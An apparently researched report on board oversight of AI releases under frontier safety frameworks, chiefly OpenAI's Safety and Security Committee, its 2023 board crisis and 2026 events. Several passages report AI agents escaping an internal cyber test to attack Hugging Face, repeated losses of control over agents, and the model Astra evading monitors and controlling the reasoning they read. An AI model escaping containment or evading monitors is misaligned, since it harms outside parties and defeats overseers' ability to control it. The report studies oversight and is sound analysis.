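# How Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Involve Boards of Directors, and Whether Outsiders Gain a Lever

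## What boards do, and what a safety framework can ask of them

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company tried one out that September. Around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The policies differ in name (OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy) and in content, but in most of them the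 developer sets capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous without new protections, and promises to test for them. Nine of the twelve also state conditions for holding back a release.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write one, publish it and comply with it, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. Frameworks consist mostly of instructions to engineers and managers. The board of directors oversees a company's management and can appoint and remove its chief executive. Frameworks vary considerably in how much they involve the board.

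### How a release decision runs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the usual sequence of steps in more detail than most frameworks do. Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may be near a threshold. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model.

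If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protection against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains. The SAG then recommends release, further testing, or release on different terms, but the chief executive or a designee decides whether to go ahead and accepts the remaining risk. They can do so without waiting for the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". The board becomes involved only after these steps, through its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the process.

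Some of this detail may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after one of its models came close to the critical threshold for cyber capability. The sequence of evaluation, internal review, recommendation and executive decision is common across the industry. In the policies that METR collected, Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to its chief scientist, a leadership team at Meta approves releases, and senior executives decide at Microsoft and Amazon. The South Korean company Naver is unusual in that its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions on the risks that reach it. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, consists of four company officers, including the general counsel, and is not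 a board of directors.

How clearly do these documents say who decides? Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve policies against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Protocols for go/no-go decisions were the best part of decision-making: ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more. Yet they also found it unclear who holds final decision or veto rights, and found that most companies hedge serious steps such as a pause with phrases like "may consider". The two findings fit together. A company can describe the ordinary road to release quite well and leave open who could close it. (The scores cover written commitments, so they are no guide to what a company does in practice.)

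Public release is also only one of several points at which a developer can review a model's safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI tightened the research stage after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A board whose rights begin at public launch would become involved only after a danger of that kind had arisen.

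### Boards, committees and independent directors

Most of the relevant company law comes from Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, and other states have similar laws. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The words "under the direction of" matter because directors, most of whom have other jobs, seldom run anything themselves. They choose or confirm the senior officers, settle the largest questions and oversee the rest, while managers make the daily decisions, which by default include model releases. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its corporate law, adds that directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. The courts have built on these to develop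 a duty of oversight, which concerns how directors watch for serious risks.

A board normally decides by a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, so a single worried director can argue and ask questions but cannot stop a launch.

Boards hand much of their work to committees of one or more directors, each assigned a subject such as audit, pay or safety. A committee's charter sets out its subject, membership and powers. Delaware law lets a committee use nearly all the powers of the full board, but only to the extent that the board's resolution or the company's bylaws provide. The charter's wording therefore matters, because a committee that may "review" releases has a different job from one that must "approve" them. The board can normally rewrite a charter that it wrote.

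In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove them with or without cause. Companies can change these rules in their founding certificate. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can by default remove them only for cause. A company can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic uses a special class of shares to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect some of its board. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors often choose their own successors.

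An independent director is usually one who does not work for the company and has no significant tie to it or its managers that might sway his or her judgment. The Delaware statute uses a narrower concept, the disinterested director, which applies to one transaction at a time. If a director or officer has a personal stake in a deal with the company, informed approval in good faith by a majority of the directors without such a stake can protect the deal from challenge. An ordinary product launch is not such a deal, so independent directors have a role in it only if a company document gives them one. For example, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's safety committee would become an independent committee of the board.

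A chief executive who sits on the board knows exactly what the tests found, but she is judging her own launch date. Outside directors are more independent because they have no launch date to defend, but they know mainly what her staff have told them.

### Four decision rights

A decision right is what a document entitles a body to do about a decision. Nearly all the decision rights in the frameworks and charters fall into four types. A board that is *informed* receives the facts or the outcome. A board that is *consulted* gives its view before the decision, but management can ignore it. A board that *approves* has to agree before the decision can take effect. A board that *can block* may stop or reverse a decision that would otherwise stand.

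Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Thursday. Its internal safety group finds that the safeguards against cyber misuse fail too often and recommends two more weeks of work. A rival is due to launch the following Monday, and the chief executive wants to go ahead. The board has a safety committee of three directors, all of whom would side with the safety group if asked.

If the committee has only a right to be informed, the model launches on Thursday. The chief executive must send the directors the report, but unless the charter sets a deadline, she can send it on Friday, after the launch. The directors can protest, press the full board to meet, and as a last resort seek her dismissal, but they have no vote on the launch.

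If they have a right to be consulted, she must hear them by Wednesday. All three tell her to wait. She may still launch, but the minutes now record that they warned her, which could influence her and, later, a judge.

If a committee has a right to approve, the model stays where it is until the committee votes yes. It waits if two directors vote no or if the directors cannot find an hour to meet. Because delay then hurts management, managers have a reason to bring the evidence early.

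If the committee instead has a right to block, the launch goes ahead on Thursday unless the directors act. If the report reaches them late on Wednesday and two of them are on aeroplanes, the model is released before they can stop it. A right to block is therefore weaker in practice than a right to approve, because busy part-time directors will often do nothing. The value of a power to reverse a release afterwards also depends on the kind of release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make it work, other people have already downloaded.

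Real documents mix these rights, sometimes in one sentence. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, staff present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which gives the committee a right to be informed. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR excerpted, since replaced, the board approved changes "in consultation with" the trust. The coding company Magic needs its board's approval to change the benchmark levels that trigger its safety commitments. These last two are rights over the rulebook, which a board can hold without having a say in any particular release.

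### When board power matters

Even a strong right has little effect unless the board learns the facts in time, has the authority to act on them, and can remain in place after acting.

What a board learns depends on when staff report to it and what they choose to pass on. Magic's policy requires engineers to tell the board immediately if a model passes the set benchmarks, and it also requires a staff report each quarter. The immediate notice is far more useful, since a quarterly report can easily arrive after a release. At Naver, a working group decides which risks to raise with the board, so the board has the final say only on those risks. Delaware law does little to push directors to look beyond what they are told, because it fully protects those who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. That protection is reasonable, since directors cannot test a model themselves, but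 it leaves them relying on the people whose decision they are meant to check.

A board committee has the authority its charter gives it, while the full board of an ordinary Delaware company has general authority over the business and could halt a release even if the safety framework never mentioned directors. For the full board, a written right to approve releases mostly makes review routine, because it puts every covered launch on the agenda. Without that right, someone has to call a meeting and challenge the chief executive.

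Charters do not address whether directors can withstand the backlash from blocking a release. Holders of a majority of the shares may lawfully remove directors who stop a lucrative launch, without giving a reason. Directors who keep their seats may still have to back down if investors withhold money or senior staff threaten to leave. Directors who foresee this may never use the power, which makes it hard to tell whether no release deserved blocking or they were afraid to block one.

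### Outside levers

An outside lever is a way for someone who is neither a manager nor a director to change a company's decision or the people who make it. Shareholders have one because they elect directors, but this affects decisions only indirectly. According to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, shareholders have no right to run the business from day to day. A court has a lever when it can order a company to change its conduct, even if the board disagrees.

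Companies can give outsiders a great deal of visibility without giving up any control. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may get to see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms let the public learn more, but they cover access and publication and don't give assessors the right to stop a training run. That same week California sued OpenAI over its safety record, and if the suit succeeds, it could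 force the company to change course.

The two are connected, since a shareholder or a state attorney general who knows nothing has little to act on. But neither guarantees the other, and an attentive board does not guarantee either. Directors may read every test result under a duty of confidence while the public reads a summary. The published frameworks do not close that gap by themselves. Stelling and colleagues concluded that they work better as tools for a company's own work on risk than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

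So there are two questions to answer about each developer. If management wants to release a model that the directors believe is too dangerous, can the directors block the release and keep their seats? If they could block it but choose not to, can anyone outside the boardroom force them to, or replace them?

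## OpenAI: the written powers of the Safety and Security Committee

On paper, OpenAI's directors can stop a model release, but the documents differ on whether management has to ask them first. Under the company's safety framework, management decides and the board may reverse the decision. Under an agreement OpenAI signed with California in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract behind that right.

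OpenAI also has two boards. It began as a non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board.

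### How the committee came about

OpenAI published *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its safety framework, in December 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman's dismissal and return as chief executive. The framework already allowed the board to overrule management. But the board had no safety committee at the time, and the evidence stayed mostly among staff, with a technical team sending regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The full board therefore needed someone to tell it when to overrule management.

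The board formed the first SSC in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive. The heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security also joined, as did the chief scientist. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became a member in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. The employees were useful for reviewing procedures because they knew them best, but a committee that included the chief executive and his senior staff could hardly act as a check on him.

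In September 2024, after the review, OpenAI announced an independent committee whose named members included neither Altman nor any other employee. Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

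That wording does not make clear whether the committee could delay a release by its own vote or needed the approval of the full board, on which Altman sat. On 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement, the board adopted a written consent to set out the committee's authority. That document may answer the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned a single safety and security framework with clear success criteria for launches, and that the SSC would approve the framework. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published seven months later, gave the SSC no right to approve the framework or changes to it.

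### Who decides under the current framework

Appendix B of version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, gives directors a role in the process by which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations and the chief executive or a designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports and information from management. Where necessary, "the Board may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of ...".

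Management therefore decides by default, and the SSC does not have to act before a launch. Appendix B does not require management to tell the committee about an upcoming release or to wait while directors review it. If directors hear of a decision early enough, they can have the board reverse it before the model goes out; otherwise they can only try to undo the launch.

The power to reverse decisions also belongs to the full board. Appendix B only lets the committee itself see and review information and demand reports. The right to demand reports is somewhat useful because directors don't have to wait for management to volunteer them, but they do have to know what to ask for.

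Directors have no assigned part in several other decisions that could matter as much as a launch. The SAG recommends changes to the framework, and management decides on them. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first judge that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. When a danger develops quickly, the SAG's chair coordinates the response with management. The board could presumably use its general power to reverse any of these decisions too, once it learned of them.

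The framework also covers only severe harms, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three routes to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A release that poses only lesser dangers need not go through this chain.

As far as outsiders can tell, Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, was still current in mid-November 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 framework when it rated the model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level. The latest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page on 10 November did not include a replacement.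 A week later, OpenAI still described the SSC's part in risk decisions as oversight.

OpenAI had written version 2 on the assumption that it would update the framework before any model became Critical. It left the safeguards for that level unspecified and wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by people from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, argued that the company was improvising protections for Astra that it should have settled in advance. Without specified safeguards, the SSC has no published standard for judging whether Astra's are good enough, and outsiders have none for judging the committee.

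### The October 2025 agreements

The strongest terms on the SSC come from OpenAI's agreements with two states over its corporate structure. In 2024, OpenAI proposed to free its for-profit business from the non-profit's oversight. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. Under pressure from both, OpenAI left the non-profit in control. In late October 2025, the two states agreed not to object to the revised restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments made to Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement of 28 numbered paragraphs, contains those made to California.

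Both states required the SSC to remain a committee of the non-profit. It oversees and reviews the whole group's safety and security processes for developing and deploying models. It can require protective measures, including halting a release, even if the model has met the thresholds that would otherwise permit release.

This goes well beyond Appendix B. The committee itself can halt a launch, so three or four directors could stop one without first winning a vote of a board that includes the chief executive. Management cannot overcome the committee's objection by showing that the model met the framework's requirements.

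A power to halt works only if the directors act in time. California obtained a promise of something stronger. The Foundation and the for-profit company were to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, consistent with practice before the restructuring. If that right covers each major release, the company cannot launch one until the committee votes yes. Since the right was meant to match earlier practice, this would also mean that OpenAI already followed a stricter procedure in 2025 than the one in its published framework.

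The approval right can also be read more narrowly. The memorandum ties it to the SSC's oversight of "processes and practices", so the contract might require the committee's consent to a testing procedure and leave individual launches to management. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI favours the wider reading. He said in May 2026 that some models had been delayed because the committee asked for more data "prior to final review". That suggests the committee normally reviews models before release, though it doesn't show that the committee has a right to do so. The answer depends on the contract and on OpenAI's interpretation of "safety and security", and as Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI has published neither.

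It is also unclear whether the SSC could stop a training run or an internal test. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the most drastic measure that either state's terms mention is halting a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no release to halt.

California and Delaware also limited what directors may consider. On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule binds SSC members in their committee work. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance shareholders' interests against other interests. Removing that duty on safety issues should help a director who wants to delay a lucrative model, because an investor could not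 easily complain that she had neglected his returns. The rule is much less useful against directors who are too lenient. They can argue that the mission itself requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and it would be hard to prove in court that they were thinking about money.

The chair of the SSC must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the for-profit company's. Kolter, the chair, may still attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, along with any additional material they get on safety and security. This partly solves the problem of late information, since he should hear of a launch plan when they do. But he has no vote there, and his right to the same papers doesn't help if management tells the company's board nothing.

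The Foundation's board created the SSC and can change its authority. The memorandum requires the board to notify California in advance of such a change, but not to obtain the state's consent. A special class of shares, Class N, also gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the for-profit company's directors and the power to remove them, so it could in theory dismiss a company board that defied the SSC. However, Not For Private Gain counted ten Foundation directors in September 2026, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would have had to dismiss themselves.

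### What the states learn and how they can enforce the terms

The California Attorney General is entitled to the following information and meetings.

| Matter | What OpenAI owes the state |
|---|---|
| Contract giving the SSC its approval right | A copy, promptly, and any material amendments |
| Material change to the SSC's authority | Advance notice, with no set period |
| Change of control of the for-profit company, change to its mission, loss or material reduction of the Foundation's Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California | 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents |
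| Operations and progress towards the mission | Meetings with senior company staff every quarter, and with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year |

Delaware is likewise entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California can hire experts to examine the transactions that need 21 days' notice and charge the Foundation for their work.

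Almost all of this concerns the company's structure. OpenAI does not have to notify either state before it releases a model or when the SSC objects to one. The regular meetings are with managers and a different committee of the Foundation, so the attorney general's staff could go a year without speaking to a member of the SSC. They can still put safety on the agenda and ask about it.

California can enforce the memorandum in the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI accepted in advance. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. California's attorney general promised not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate and complete. If the company misled him, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him. He also reserved all his other rights. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of non-profits,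 which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and she also kept the right to go to court.

The memorandum sets no fines and does not let the attorney general order a pause himself, so he would have to ask a judge. His case would be fairly simple if OpenAI moved the SSC into the for-profit company, put the committee's chair on that company's board or launched a model that the committee had halted, since each would plainly break a written term. It would be much harder if the SSC reviewed a dangerous model and allowed its release. The agreements allow the committee to halt a release but do not require it to in any particular case, so the state would have to show that directors had failed in their broader duties to the mission.

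Members of the public, shareholders and employees are not parties to the memorandum. Someone who believes that OpenAI has broken it can ask the attorney general to act, but he may not. Outsiders still have more leverage than usual, because a public official can sue over the committee's powers and OpenAI cannot quietly drop them as it could a voluntary policy.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

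OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and described the new document as applying the relevant parts of that framework. Under the new document, only material updates to its own text go to the SSC.

The SAG, senior safety and security staff, the general counsel, the chief compliance officer or executives can propose an update, and OpenAI's legal department runs the process. The SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for EU compliance, receive material changes. OpenAI does not commit to showing directors a change before it takes effect, or to dropping one they dislike. In 2024 OpenAI promised that the SSC would approve its safety framework. Unless the unpublished contract covers such changes, the SSC now has only a right to be informed of them.

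For decisions on releases, the new framework only refers readers to Appendix B, which limits what a regulator can do with the framework. According to Not For Private Gain, California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to comply with its own framework. OpenAI would clearly fail to comply if it never presented a material update to the SSC. A case over a launch without the SSC's review would be far weaker, because Appendix B does not require such a review, even if the framework's reference makes the appendix binding.

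### Members, and who chooses them

The SSC appears to have five members. OpenAI's list from September 2024 named Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, all of whom were still Foundation directors two years later. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, according to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He helped pioneer training language models on human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. He has also advised the US government's AI standards centre. He and Kolter are the committee's two specialists in machine learning.

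The Foundation has no shareholders, so its board fills its own seats, and the board also decides who sits on the SSC. Neither state has a vote on the appointments. The states' terms fix which boards the chair may sit on, but they do not require the other members to have technical knowledge or to be free of business ties with OpenAI. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. A delay to a new model could therefore affect his own company's product, which matters even if he is not biased.

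D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the for-profit company's board, but Christiano does not. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reported that he attends its meetings as a non-voting observer, like Kolter. His appointment seems to meet a deadline in the agreements, which gave OpenAI one year from the restructuring to have a second director who serves only on the non-profit's board. He easily fits the wording of Delaware's agreement, but California's refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the non-profit), which, read strictly, might mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

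All five are part-time. The for-profit company has to lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore have its own analysts, and even access to models, if the board insisted. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, the directors have to rely on briefings from the managers whose launches they are reviewing.

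### What OpenAI has to publish

None of the published documents requires OpenAI to disclose any SSC decision. For major releases, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to publishing information about the tests, their results and management's reasons for deploying, though OpenAI may redact this information to protect safety or intellectual property. The Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to publish a log of material changes, with its justifications, within 30 days of an update, but the log does not have to include the SSC's view of the changes.

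The agreements with the states also require a yearly public report on progress towards the mission, the first due in late October 2026. Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to use the report to explain when and why the committee had delayed or halted a model, but the memorandum does not require this. The public knows only from Kolter's sworn testimony that the SSC has formally asked for two delays. When a model comes out on schedule, an outsider cannot tell whether the committee approved it, raised objections and then gave way, or never looked at it.

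## OpenAI: what the board did in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI's directors have publicly overruled its management once, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. He had the job back within five days. In 2026 the company twice paused training and then held back a new model, but it announced each decision as the company's own, and outsiders cannot tell what part the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) played.

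### What the directors did not know in 2023

The non-profit's board had six members at the time. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outside directors. The board had no safety committee yet, so the outside directors relied largely on Altman for information about risk.

Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board was not told in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to Toner, he gave the board inaccurate information on several occasions about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked.

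One such process was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, which reviewed new models before release. Despite its name, it was not a committee of the board of directors. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the joint body had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India before the joint body approved the test, and that a director learned of this from an employee in the corridor, just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied to the *New York Times* that the Indian test had involved GPT-4, then conceded that some users had received answers from an early version.

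In Hagey's last example, from 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought the later GPT-4 Turbo model did not need the joint body's review. When she checked, the company's top lawyer said he did not know where Altman had got that impression.

The test in India probably did little harm, but it mattered to the directors because they relied on the joint body's review. If a partner could skip that review without anyone telling the directors, they had less protection than they thought.

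Altman disputes much of this. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in May 2024, he said that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection, that OpenAI had discussed its release plans with the board, and that ChatGPT was a low-key research preview built on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for about eight months. His point about ChatGPT is fair, since hardly anyone foresaw its success and many boards would not expect a warning about a new interface for an old model. But it does not address the claims about what he told directors and colleagues regarding the joint body's approvals.

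### Five days in November

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later showed how the directors built their case against Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that the outside directors had asked him to write a 52-page memo, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Many of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of the allegations with the people involved. He did not show Altman the memo because he feared Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear. He also called the process rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

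Sutskever and the three outside directors then voted to dismiss Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chair, resigned the same day. Over the following weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the directors had given them no evidence against him. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

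Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

The board's legal power was never in much doubt, and no investor or employee had a vote on these decisions. Investors and employees still won because OpenAI could not operate without its staff or Microsoft's computers, and the directors could not replace either in a weekend.

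The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

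OpenAI's new leadership cited the finding on safety against Toner, but the finding is compatible with most of what she said. A director can lose trust in a chief executive because he misreports safety reviews, without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The summary is too short to show whether WilmerHale considered that distinction, and OpenAI has not published the full findings. Altman apologised in 2024 for how he had handled a dispute with a former director, and in January 2025 he called the 2023 episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included.

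The trial did not settle these disputes either. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, reported that the statute of limitations barred Musk's claims and that his lawyer planned to appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, there was no ruling on whose testimony about 2023 was right.

D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept his seat, now sits on the SSC. He has seen what can happen to directors who confront management. But the committee has a milder power than the one the old board used. It can ask for two more weeks of testing, which threatens nobody's job and is unlikely to make staff resign. It can also give management its reasons privately, before anyone outside the company takes sides.

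### The Hugging Face attack and the August pause

In November 2025 the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that the committee dealt with much more than catastrophic risks. Fortune (2025), which carried the interview, gave the example of a chatbot whose poor design harms people's mental health. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, before the events of the summer, he testified about two delays.

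In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cyber test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If that is true, management could not have warned the SSC in time.

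The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that, according to the complaint, the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. The important question for the board is how many of these incidents the SSC heard about, and when. Staff who missed the signs had nothing to pass on, but if they saw them and told only their managers, the directors were in much the same position as in 2023.

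After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next model, Astra. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke to the press, and Altman explained the pause on X, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety work, as quoted by the AI consultancy SmarterX. The largest run stayed on hold longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, once it met new security requirements.

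OpenAI did describe who would stop a run in future. Fortune (2026) reported that automated monitors should alert the internal safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run or evaluation immediately. Leaving this to staff makes sense, since five part-time directors could not meet that quickly. But the company can take days to decide whether to restart a large run after an incident, so it has time to ask a committee. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

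Brockman came closest to naming a decision-maker. In a podcast interview with Bloomberg, he said OpenAI had slowed several runs and gone through a painful overhaul of its processes. Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026) reports that he also said "Mark or Jakob" (Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Pachocki) actually decide where computing power for research goes. That allocation largely determines which runs go ahead. But Brockman was describing how the company normally works and did not say who ordered the pause.

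### Releasing Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. The company was already pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It released the model two days later.

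The Preparedness Framework leaves the judgment on safeguards to management. OpenAI wrote only that "we believe" the safeguards are adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, explained what the Critical rating meant at a press briefing that day. OpenAI did not mention the SSC or the board in its posts of 7 August and 1 September, or in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September.

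That last document reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, and that it was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning those monitors read. A safety committee would surely want to discuss this finding. OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model was also less likely to break safety restrictions, and because the evasion had appeared largely in tests that pushed the model towards it. Reasonable directors could accept that argument or ask for more evidence first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard the argument before the launch.

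One press report does connect the committee to the release. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) reported that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. This fits the approval right in the California agreement, but Сизов did not report that the committee voted on Astra. The article also noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety since then.

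### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

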